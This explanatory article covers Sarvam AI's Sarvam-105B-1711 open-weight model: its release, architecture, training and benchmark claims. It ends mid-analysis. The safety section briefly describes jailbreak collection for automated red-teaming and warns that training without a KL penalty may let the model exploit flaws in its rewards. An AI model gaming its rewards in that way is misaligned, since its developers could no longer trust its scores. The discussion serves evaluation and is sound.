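# Sarvam-105B-1711: Sarvam AI's upgraded open-weight language model

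## What Sarvam released in November 2026

Sarvam-105B-1711 is a large language model that the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI released on 22 November 2026. It upgrades Sarvam-105B, a model with 105 billion parameters that the company presented in February, by replacing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model writes. Sarvam develops language and speech models for India's languages and sells access to them. In June 2026 it raised US$234 million at a valuation of US$1.5 billion, including US$150 million from the IT services company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

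Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar announced the release. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as calling the model "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". Sarvam uses "Flash-Lite class" for small, fast, cheap models like Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which it claims to match at less than a fifth of the price. Kumar also claimed significant gains over the first version in reasoning, Indian languages and tool calling. In tool calling, a model outputs a request in a fixed format for another program to run a function and return the result, for instance to look up a customer's balance during a phone call.

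Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam also claims progress on "co-work" tasks. The term seems to mean office work of the kind Sarvam's Indus Cowork product handles. Output costs ₹25 (about 27 US cents) per million tokens, an introductory rate that runs to the end of 2026.

The company's broadest claim is that the model "sets a new Pareto frontier" in its class, on an average of instruction following, chat, tool calling and Indian languages. A model is on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost if any rival that is more accurate also costs more, and any cheaper rival is less accurate. This is a weaker claim than being the best, because several models can be on the frontier at once.

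*印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, gives an average score of 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6 for the first version. On a measure of Indian-language ability, the score rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Both results come from Sarvam's own testing. According to the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies the weights, the scores are not independent audits in real banks, call centres or government offices.

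The language figure is also hard to interpret. When Sarvam published the first version in March, its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reported that the model won 90% of head-to-head comparisons on Indian-language prompts. The same model scores 30.1 on the November measure. The two tests must measure quite different things, and neither score can serve as a general grade for the model's Hindi or Tamil.

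### What came with the weights

Sarvam put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, in two formats. The smaller, a compressed 65-gigabyte version, fits on a single Nvidia workstation card. Kanchwala reports that Sarvam is also releasing "recipes" for inference and for training. An inference recipe would normally contain the settings and scripts for running the finished model efficiently. A training recipe would help developers train the model further on their own material.

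The model is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to Sarvam AI's documentation page, *Sarvam-105B*. This standard permissive software licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially, provided that they pass on the licence and existing notices and mark the files they have changed. A company can therefore build a paid product on the weights without asking or paying Sarvam.

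Customers of Sarvam's own paid service got the upgrade automatically. According to Sarvam AI's changelog, both of its 105B offerings, the main model and a variant for live conversation, now run on the "1711 weights" (the changelog does not explain the number). The model names and request format stayed the same, so existing applications now get answers from the new weights without any change to their code. This is convenient, but it also leaves no sign in the code of when the model changed, and prompts tuned to the first version are worth testing again.

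The documentation page lists Sarvam-105B-1711 as the current weights, but the scores under that label are the ones Sarvam published for the original model in March, not results for the upgrade. They include 98.6 on the mathematics test Math500 and 49.5 on the web-search test BrowseComp.

### The basic terms

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions are good. The resulting values are usually called weights, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The 105 billion in the model's name is a rounded count of its parameters. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the original model at 106 billion. Only about 10.3 billion parameters are used to process any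 one piece of text.

Those pieces are tokens. A token may be a whole short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. How much the model can read, how fast it writes and what it costs are all measured in tokens. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the tokeniser, the component that cuts up the text. If a tokeniser cuts Odia words into many small fragments, an Odia speaker pays more than an English speaker for the same message. CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India* reports that Sarvam built its tokeniser from scratch to cover all 22 of India's scheduled languages (those listed in the constitution) across 12 scripts.

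The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the answer in progress. Sarvam's documentation lists 128,000 tokens for the main model, very roughly 95,000 English words, and 32,000 for the conversational variant. The new weights are listed elsewhere at 160,000. The weights may be able to handle 160,000 tokens while Sarvam's service accepts only 128,000, so 128,000 is the safer figure for anyone planning to use the service.

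Sarvam-105B-1711 is a reasoning model, meaning it can write out its working before it gives its visible answer. This tends to help with mathematics, code and multi-step tasks, but it takes time and uses tokens that count towards the output. On Sarvam's service, reasoning is on by default for the main model and always off for the conversational variant, because it would keep callers waiting.

"Open-weight" means that anyone may download the model's weights. Sarvam and much of the press call its models open-source, but that term means something different. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code it was built from, so others can inspect and rebuild it. Weights are more like the finished program, in that a developer can run them and train them further but cannot tell from them how they were produced. To rebuild the model, an outsider would also need the training data and the full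 training code. Sarvam curated its datasets in-house, and its March post describes them only by kind (code, web pages, mathematics, specialised knowledge, multilingual text). The recipes add to what the weights provide, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the model without the data.

### The models that came before

Sarvam AI's *Latest News*, the company's list of its own posts, dates Sarvam-1 to 24 October 2024. The company billed that model as "the first Indian language LLM" (large language model). On 26 April 2025 it announced that the Indian government had selected it to build a "sovereign" large language model, one under India's own control. Its next model, Sarvam-M, appeared on 23 May 2025 and was not yet sovereign. Sarvam made this 24-billion-parameter model by further training a foreign one, which NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025) lists as Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model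 from the French company Mistral.

The original Sarvam-105B was the first large model that Sarvam could present as entirely its own. The company showed it with the smaller Sarvam-30B on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It had trained both models from scratch in India, using computing power subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme. The reception outside India was less favourable than the company's own account of the model. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked the 105B below four other open-weight reasoning models of about the same size.

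Sarvam withdrew Sarvam-M from its service in June (Sarvam AI, 2026) and Sarvam-30B in July (Sarvam AI, 2026). This left the 105B, which it upgraded in November, as the only chat model of its own that the company still offered there.

Sarvam launched two other products in November, shortly before the upgraded 105B. The first was Prism, a decision model, which Webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026) reported on 4 November. A program gives Prism a question and a fixed set of options, and Prism returns a probability for each option instead of writing a reply as a chat model would. This suits tasks such as routing a complaint to the right department. Sarvam built Prism on the 105B, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*, and also published its weights. The second product, Token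 Factory, launched on 16 November. It is a paid service that runs Sarvam's model and other companies' open-weight models on hardware in India. It drew criticism because most of its models are Chinese, and that criticism was continuing when Sarvam released the upgraded 105B six days later.

### When the original became open

Accounts of the original model's open release differ by a few weeks. Kumar has said that Sarvam finished and open-sourced the model in February 2026, and reports on the upgrade repeat this, but sources from the time point to early March. Padmanabhan wrote in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), a report on the February summit, that the company "will" release both models as open source, so the weights were not yet out on 18 February. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) dates the official rollout to 6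 March, and API Evangelist's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* (2026) gives the same date for Sarvam's own post about it.

The cloud company Vultr's *Sarvam 105b* lists the release date as 5 March, a day earlier. The suggested citation in Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, the model card for a compressed version, has an access date of 3 March. The files probably went up shortly before the announcement. The best estimate is that the presentation was on 18 February and the open release on 6 March, and that Kumar's "February" refers loosely to the presentation.

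### The models Sarvam has promised

Kumar said on 22 November that Sarvam would release several more models over the following two weeks, covering vision, speech and edge AI, which runs on devices such as phones and laptops instead of in a data centre. Sarvam already had products in all three areas. A February factsheet from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau lists Bulbul for text-to-speech, Saaras for speech-to-text and Sarvam Vision for reading documents. Sarvam had announced its edge work that same month. The new models could be updates to these products or something different.

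The two weeks end on 6 December. As of 3 December, the changelog listed no new vision, speech or edge model. The closest entry was a new feature that lets Saaras v4, a speech model Sarvam added in July, give the start and end time of every word in a recording. The changelog covers the company's hosted products, so it might not list a model published only as a download.

Sarvam also plans to develop a model with around a trillion parameters, nearly ten times the size of the 105B. It announced the plan on 30 July 2026 at the first Sarvam Epoch, the company's conference, according to IT之家's *印度人工智能企业 Sarvam AI 将开发 T 级模型* (2026). Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Sarvam intends to build the model from scratch in India and price it at a fifth of what global rivals charge.

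The only deadline comes from 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese finance site and so a weak source. It gives six months, which would mean the end of January 2027, so the model is not yet late. It also lists coding, cybersecurity and scientific research as the fields in which the model is meant to compete. Sarvam's documentation still describes the 105B as the company's flagship.

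## How the model is built and trained

Sarvam AI appears to have upgraded the model without redesigning it. The company's documentation lists the same number of experts and the same type of attention as for the original Sarvam-105B, so the layer sizes it published for the original should still apply.

Both versions are mixture-of-experts transformers. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a stack of similar layers. An ordinary transformer uses all of its layers' weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, most of each layer consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more weights than it uses for any one token.

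### One token's path through the network

If the word "balance" at the end of the message "Tell me my account balance" is a single token, the tokeniser replaces it with a number that identifies one row of a table. The table has 262,144 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, according to ApX's *Sarvam-105B*, a third-party specification sheet. Each row is a list of 4,096 numbers, called a vector. At this stage, the vector for "balance" is the same whether the text is about a bank account or a gymnast.

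The vector then goes through 32 layers. Each layer applies attention to the vector and adds the result to it, then does the same with a feed-forward network.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Here it can use "account" to settle the meaning of "balance". Each layer has 64 attention heads, according to Vultr's *How to Deploy Sarvam 105b on NVIDIA GPUs*. Each head separately computes a query vector from the current token's vector and compares it with a key vector for each token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value vector the head passes on.

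The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. In the first layer, it is a single "dense" network that every token uses in full. NVIDIA describes the other 31 layers as each having 128 routed experts and one shared expert. A small component called the router selects eight of the 128 routed experts for each token, and the shared expert processes every token.

Nvidia says the shared expert handles common features and the routed experts handle specialised tasks. This specialisation develops during training and is often hard to describe in human terms. Developers do not normally assign experts to subjects such as Tamil or tax law. The router makes a new selection in every layer, from about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of eight experts out of 128.

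After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output table to get a score for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, and the software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model writes its reasoning tokens the same way it writes its visible answer.

### How the router chooses

The router holds 4,096 numbers for each expert. It combines these with the token's vector to get one raw number per expert, and a sigmoid function turns each raw number into a score between 0 and 1. The layer's output is then

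output = shared(x) + 2.5 × (g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x))

where x is the token's vector as it enters the feed-forward part, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and each g is an expert's share of the eight scores. The factor of 2.5 comes from the original's model card, by Sarvam AI. The division into shares is a setting in the configuration of the smaller Sarvam-30B on Hugging Face, and the 105B probably works the same way.

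Many earlier models used a softmax function instead of a sigmoid. Softmax forces the scores to add up to 1, so a higher score for one expert means lower scores for the rest. A sigmoid scores each expert independently. In its March post, Sarvam AI reports that the sigmoid spread work more evenly among the experts and reduced "routing collapse", in which the router sends most tokens to a few experts. Collapse tends to reinforce itself, since an expert that gets few tokens learns little and the router becomes even less likely to choose it. It also wastes hardware, because the chips that hold the most-used experts become a bottleneck.

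The traditional remedy for uneven use of experts is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective. It works but also pulls the weights away from what is best for predicting text. Sarvam instead gave each expert a bias, a small number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. In the usual form of this method, the bias affects only which experts are picked, and the original score still determines how much each one contributes.

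Suppose two experts are candidates for the eighth place. One has a score of 0.62 and a bias of −0.05, for a total of 0.57. The other has a score of 0.60 and a bias of +0.01, for a total of 0.61. The second expert gets the token, and the layer calculates that expert's share (g in the formula) from the score of 0.60, without the bias.

Sarvam does not explain how it adjusts the biases. The common rule, which DeepSeek-V3 (an open-weight Chinese model) uses, appears in the code of MaxText, an open-source library for training language models. After each batch, the training program counts how many tokens each expert received. It then changes each expert's bias by a small fixed amount, down if the expert received more tokens than average and up if it received fewer. With 16,000 tokens and eight choices per token, each expert in a layer receives 1,000 tokens on average. An expert that received 1,400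 becomes slightly harder to select, and one that received 700 becomes slightly easier to select.

### Where the 105 billion parameters are

Each expert consists of three tables of weights, which NVIDIA's documentation page *Sarvam* calls the gate, up and down projections. Two of them each convert the 4,096-number vector into 2,048 numbers, and the third converts the combined result back to 4,096. One expert therefore has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 25,165,824 weights. The rest of the weight count can be calculated from the published sizes.

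| Part of the model | Calculation | All weights (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 31 layers × 128 experts × 25.2 million (8 experts active) | 99.86 | 6.24 |
| Shared experts | 31 layers × 25.2 million | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 32 layers × 94.6 million | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Dense network in the first layer | 3 × 4,096 × 16,384 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Routers | 31 layers × 128 × 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
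| Input and output tables | 2 × 262,144 × 4,096 | 2.15 | not counted |
| **Total** | | **about 106.0** | **about 10.3** |

Two of these rows depend on assumptions. The attention figure is correct only if the model does not compress its queries, although some similar models do. The last row is correct only if the model has separate tables for input and output. A single table for both would bring the total to 105.0 billion, so the outside counts of 106 billion suggest that there are two.

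The layer sizes add up to the published figure of 10.3 billion active parameters only if the input and output tables are left out. The model uses the output table for every token it generates, and including it would bring the active count to about 11.3 billion. The figure of 9 billion given at the February launch is too low for these layer sizes, which add up to about 9.5 billion even without the shared experts.

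ApX lists the dense network in the first layer as 2,048 wide, while Sarvam's model card gives 16,384. The narrower network would lower the active parameter count to 10.1 billion, so the model card is probably right.

About 94% of the weights are in the routed experts, and each token uses a sixteenth of those, so the model needs little computation for its size. All 106 billion weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may use any of them.

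### How attention saves memory

To generate each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, in every layer. Recomputing them each time would be very slow, so the software stores them in the KV cache. In a long conversation the cache can need more memory than is available, and it limits how many users one machine can serve at a time.

Each attention head in Sarvam-105B has a key of 192 numbers and a value of 128 for each token. Ordinary attention with 64 such heads would store 64 × (192 + 128) = 20,480 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores 576, about 36 times fewer.

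It does this by compressing the token's vector before storing anything. One table of weights reduces the 4,096 numbers to a short summary, the "latent" vector, and also produces a small key that records the token's position. The cache holds only these two items. When the model processes a later token, each head uses its own table to rebuild its keys and values from the shared summary. Sarvam's model card lists the sizes 192, 128 and 576 but not how the 576 numbers are split between the summary and the position key. The split is probably 512 for the summary and 64 for the position key, as in DeepSeek-V3, whose attention NVIDIA calls similar.

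The model marks position by rotating parts of the keys and queries by an angle that grows with the token's place in the text. The position key is kept separate so that the compressed summaries contain no such rotations. The software can then apply the rebuilding step to the query instead of to every stored token, and compare the altered query directly with the summaries without computing the full keys.

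The figure of 576, which the model card describes as a "large head_dim" that gives each head more capacity, makes more sense as the number of values cached per token in each layer. At two bytes per value, 576 values in each of 32 layers take 36,864 bytes per token, which matches the 36 kilobytes that ApX lists. A full window of 128K tokens therefore needs about 4.8 gigabytes of cache, compared with about 172 gigabytes for ordinary attention.

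The compression can lose information. The model learns the compressing and rebuilding tables together with its other weights, so training tends to preserve the information that helps predict text.

### Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens

Sarvam trained the original in three stages. The first and longest was pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Sarvam used 12 trillion tokens for the 105B and 16 trillion for the smaller Sarvam-30B, yet found that the 105B overtook the 30B on benchmarks "remarkably early". The company takes this as a sign of efficient scaling, though larger models generally learn more from each token.

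Sarvam trained trial versions on different data mixtures before choosing the final one, which it weighted towards reasoning, factual accuracy and software. A "substantial portion" of the multilingual budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but the post gives no percentages, so the amount of Hindi or Tamil in the 12 trillion tokens is unknown. In every category, Sarvam also invested heavily in synthetic data, which is text that a program generates for training. It is especially useful for languages with little good writing online, but errors in the generating program can carry over into the model.

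Pre-training had three phases: a long main run, "mid-training" and an extension to longer texts. Sarvam does not describe mid-training in detail, but developers usually use it to move to a smaller, better selection of data before fine-tuning. The extension phase comes last because training on long texts takes a lot of compute.

Sarvam says it developed and carried out the whole process in-house. Nvidia, however, reports that its engineers helped Sarvam build the models, and that Sarvam used Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM software for pre-training and its NeMo-RL library for later stages. The accounts are compatible if "in-house" means that Sarvam ran the training and made the decisions, even though it did not write all of the underlying software.

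### Supervised fine-tuning

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to follow instructions.

Sarvam began with prompts from open datasets and used its own models to label them by subject. It found most public collections easy, repetitive and low-quality, and generated new prompts for subjects where the existing ones were too few or too simple. It produced all the answers internally, then filtered them for quality. The post does not specify whether people or models wrote the answers.

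The data also included many agentic traces, which are step-by-step records of a model using tools to work on a task. Some came from simulated environments and others from real code repositories. A trace might show a tool call, its result and the model's next decision. Such examples teach the model how to format a tool call and when to make one.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Sarvam used prompts, some of which required several turns, in mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use.

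The rewards came from automatic checks and rubrics. A program can check the results of some tasks, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the code. For qualities with no single right answer, Sarvam used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a grader to apply. These covered instruction following, formatting, structure and overall quality. Automatic checks are more reliable, because a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving a better answer. But much of what matters in customer service, such as tone and clarity in Hindi, is hard for a program to check.

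To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Sarvam used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. Right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Older methods train a second network to estimate the model's expected score on each prompt. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

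In the same example, GRPO provides no training signal if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. Sarvam therefore used early versions of its model and other open models to remove prompts that were trivially easy or that no attempt solved.

For the remaining prompts, Sarvam used adaptive sampling, which varies the number of attempts per prompt. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success is only about a third with eight attempts, but about 80% with 32. Extra attempts use computing power, so Sarvam set a fixed budget. It estimated how much the model could learn from each prompt based on the current success rate, then divided the attempts to get the most learning from the budget. Most of the attempts went to problems at the edge of the model's ability.

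Sarvam's system was also asynchronous, meaning it generated answers, scored them and updated the weights at the same time. Answers vary greatly in length, so if each step had to finish before the next began, many chips would sit idle until the longest answer was done. The drawback is that some answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained, so Sarvam limited how old those answers could be.

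The training objective also has to correct for this delay. It multiplies each token's update by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the older version wrote it. If the probability has risen from 10% to 30%, the ratio is 3. Large ratios can make training unstable, and standard GRPO often stops learning from a token once its ratio passes a limit. Sarvam based its objective on CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax that caps the ratio but still learns from the token. Sarvam reports that this was more stable. Its objective is customized, so the details may differ from this description.

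Many developers also use a penalty, called a KL term, to keep the model from drifting too far from a fixed earlier version. Sarvam left it out because it works against earning higher rewards. This gives the model more room to improve, but it also removes a safeguard against losing earlier skills or exploiting flaws in the rewards. Sarvam reports "no evidence of reward collapse", which suggests that training was stable but does not rule out that the model learned to exploit such flaws.

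### Safety training and safety tests

Sarvam did its safety training during supervised fine-tuning. It built a dataset covering standard risks and risks specific to India, guided by a list of risk categories and an internal model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The company modelled the specification on the constitutions that leading AI developers have published. Its March post does not name the India-specific risks, though incitement between religious communities and caste abuse are obvious candidates.

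Sarvam then used automated red-teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. It collected hostile prompts, including "jailbreaks" designed to get around a model's rules, and paired each with a safe answer for the model to learn from. This training works best against attacks similar to those in the collection.

Reinforcement learning may have weakened the model's earlier safety training. The safety examples came before this stage, and Sarvam's description of it mentions no safety prompts. The objective also had no KL term, so nothing in it directly preserved the earlier safety behaviour. The rubrics may have helped, and the behaviour may well have survived, but only tests of the finished model can show whether it did.

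The March post has benchmark results for general knowledge, reasoning, agentic work and Indian languages, but none for safety. One outside test is a dataset on Hugging Face that contains answers from the original Sarvam-105B, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-M to prompts with a stated risk and an expected response. It includes ratings of the answers on qualities such as fairness, privacy, reliability and safety. Overall scores, apparently out of 10, range from 5.4 to 8.1 for both the 105B and the 30B, and go as low as 3 for Sarvam-M. These ranges are limited evidence without an average or a clear scoring method. They also don't show how safe the upgraded model is, because new training can change what a model refuses.

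Anyone deploying the upgraded model to customers should test its safety in the languages those customers use. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asia, is a useful guide. Native speakers translated its English prompts into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu, aiming to preserve the intent of each prompt rather than translate word for word. Bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 prompts in each language. A literal translation can make a dangerous request harmless or meaningless, in which case a harmless answer doesn't show that the model is safe.

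### What changed in the upgrade

Sarvam's public claims about the upgrade mostly concern results. Besides the gains in tool calling and Indian languages, Kanchwala reports better instruction following, but doesn't describe the data or training methods behind these improvements. Those details are most likely to be in the training recipes.

The documentation still gives 12 trillion tokens of pre-training. If that figure is current, the gains came mainly from new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the existing model. The figure is weak evidence, because the same page still shows the March test scores. But the improvements in instruction following and tool calling also suggest this, since developers teach such skills after pre-training. The large gain in Indian languages is harder to explain. Sarvam may have added more text in those languages, or it may have taught the model to make better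 use of what it already knew, for example by answering in the right script.

The 160,000-token context window may not be new, though 葉 reports it as an expansion. The original model already used YaRN with a stretching factor of 40. YaRN stretches a model's position markings so that it can handle longer texts than it first trained on. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same factor on a starting length of 4,096 tokens, which gives 163,840, or 160K. If Sarvam started from the same length, the first version had the same theoretical limit. The window's size does not show whether the upgraded model makes better use of such long texts.

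The name "1711" may also cover more than one set of weights. Sarvam uses it for the conversational variant too, but says it trained that variant further for live dialogue, which would give it different weights from the main model. A voice agent built on the downloaded main model may therefore not talk like the conversational variant on Sarvam's service.

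## Judging the comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite

In Sarvam's own tests, Sarvam-105B-1711 averaged 73.9 across eight conversational-agent benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3, and the original Sarvam-105B averaged 42.6.

The two rivals' figures reached the press through a post on X by a user called Pratham. Kanchwala describes the post as independent, but Pratham most likely copied the numbers from Sarvam's own comparison, since Sarvam's internal results, as 葉 reports them, contain the same 73.9.

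The gap of 0.1 points is too small to show which model is better. Suppose each of the eight benchmarks had 200 pass-or-fail tasks, or 1,600 in total. At pass rates near 74%, the difference between two models would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so Sarvam's model could be 3 points better or worse than Google's. The 7.6-point lead over GPT-6 Luna would be too large to put down to chance. This margin accounts only for chance, not for choices that may favour one model, such as the wording of the prompts or how long each model may reason.

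### What the tests ask of a model

A conversational agent is a model that talks with a user and uses tools to complete tasks for them. News reports of the release give the average but not the eight scores behind it or the names of the tests. But the original's model card has one well-known test each for instruction following, chat and tool calling, which are three of the four skills behind Sarvam's broader claim. These tests show what such tasks usually look like.

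τ² Bench ("tau squared") tests tool calling and is the closest of the three to call-centre work. A second language model plays a customer, for instance an airline passenger who wants to cancel a ticket. The model under test has the airline's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing bookings. It has to ask the right questions, check whether the rules allow the cancellation, and then act or refuse. At the end, a program checks whether the bookings are as they should be. A polite, fluent conversation still fails if it leaves the wrong ticket cancelled.

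IF Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A dull or mistaken answer can still pass. Arena Hard v2 tests chat by having a judge model compare two models' answers to the same difficult prompt. The result depends partly on the judge's biases, which may favour long or neatly formatted answers.

Sarvam's documentation still shows the March scores beside the new weights. Those scores are part of a fuller set in Sarvam AI's model card for the original model, which the card compares with three open-weight rivals: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba.

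| Test | What a task looks like | Original Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | Competition maths problem | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| AIME 25 | Harder problem with a whole-number answer | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Beyond AIME | Harder still, same kind | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | University-run maths contest for schools | 85.8 | 69.2 | 90.0 | 73.9 |
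| HMMT, November 2025 | Later round of the same contest | 85.8 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice question, many subjects | 90.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| MMLU Pro | Harder version with more options | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science question | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short program for a coding contest | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
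| Writing Bench | Piece of writing that a model grades | 80.5 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| Arena Hard v2 | Difficult user request | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| IF Eval | Request with checkable conditions | 84.8 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| BrowseComp | Obscure fact to find on the web | 49.5 | 21.3 | no score | 38.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bug to fix in a software project | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
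| τ² Bench | Customer-service conversation with tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Some of these gaps are tiny in practice. AIME 25 has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and all four models are within two problems of each other. Math500 is so easy for current models that it hardly separates them.

Models with similar averages can also differ widely on individual tests. Over the 14 tests in the table with scores for both, the original Sarvam-105B averages 78.6 and gpt-oss-120b averages 79.9, but Sarvam's model is 18.1 points ahead on Beyond AIME and 17.5 behind on Arena Hard.

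The last three rows matter more to someone building an agent. On these, the original Sarvam model averages 54.3 and Qwen3-Next-80B averages 51.3. It leads by 13.3 points in customer service and 11.5 in web search, but trails by 15.9 in fixing software. Despite the similar averages, Sarvam's model is the better choice for a support line and Qwen's is the better choice for a coding assistant.

Sarvam-105B-1711 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tie on average, but their scores on individual tests could differ just as much. In an average of eight tests, a 20-point lead on one cancels out 5-point deficits on four others. A buyer needs the score on the test closest to the intended job rather than the average.

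The original model's 45.0 on SWE-bench Verified was its weakest result against these rivals and the lowest of the four. Sarvam's documentation omits it from the highlighted scores. The upgraded model may do better, but the announced gains in tool calling don't show that it has become good at repairing large programs.

### What outsiders have measured

The best outside check on Sarvam's testing covers the original model. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published on 2 April, scores the 105B at 18 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of several abilities into one number. Four open-weight reasoning models of around 100 billion parameters scored higher: INTELLECT-3 (22), GLM-4.5-Air (23), Mistral Small 4 (27) and gpt-oss-120b (33). The last of these uses about 5 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many as Sarvam's model, although Artificial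 Analysis says that all four use more.

In Sarvam's table, the same model beats GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 15 tests. Both sets of results can be correct, because the winner depends on which tests are chosen. Five of Sarvam's 15 are mathematics contests or similar problems, where the original was strong. This is a good reason not to treat the November average as a general ranking.

The two sources broadly agree on agentic tasks, the kind of work that matters for the new claim. Artificial Analysis scored the original model at 25 on its agentic index, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20. On GDPval, a test of realistic office tasks, the original was rated 773, compared with 665 for GLM-4.5-Air. These results give some independent support to the idea that Sarvam's model is better at using tools than its overall score suggests.

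The original model was very weak in some areas. On TerminalBench Hard, which tests programming and system work through a command line, it completed 1.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air and 9.1% for INTELLECT-3.

The original also did badly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero when a model declines to answer. It scored −60, the same as a model that answered every question and got 80% wrong. Artificial Analysis found that the original tried to answer far more questions than its peers did. In customer service this can be worse than a low reasoning score, because a caller can't tell an invented refund rule from a real one. Anyone testing the upgrade should include questions that the supplied material doesn't answer.

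As of early December, Artificial Analysis' page on Sarvam had no Intelligence Index score for the 105B. The index has changed since April, and version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations, including newer tests of command-line work, software engineering and physics. A future score for the upgrade would therefore not be comparable with the original's 18.

Sarvam made a similar claim when it launched the original model in February. According to NewKerala's *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*, Kumar said the model was cheaper than Google's Gemini Flash and did better on many benchmarks. He also said it beat the much larger DeepSeek R1 on several. The April results showed that such claims can be true of the chosen tests and still make a model look better than it is.

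Even if the tie with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite holds up, it only puts the upgraded model's performance on par with small, cheap models. Flash-Lite is the low-cost tier of Google's range, well below the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Larger open-weight models also outperform the original Sarvam-105B. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* compares the original with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has nearly four times as many parameters. Qwen scored 76.4 on SWE-bench Verified, against 45.0 for the Sarvam model, and 28.7 against 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The gap was smaller on MMLU Pro, where Qwen scored 87.8 against 81.7.

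### Where the 31 points could have come from

The average rose by 31.3 points in nine months, and the share of points the model missed fell by more than half. The low starting point needs explaining first. In March, the original model scored 84.8 on IF Eval, 71.0 on Arena Hard and 68.3 on τ² Bench. Averaging these with its 30.1 on the November measure of Indian languages gives 63.6 for the four skills, 21 points above the 42.6 that Sarvam now reports.

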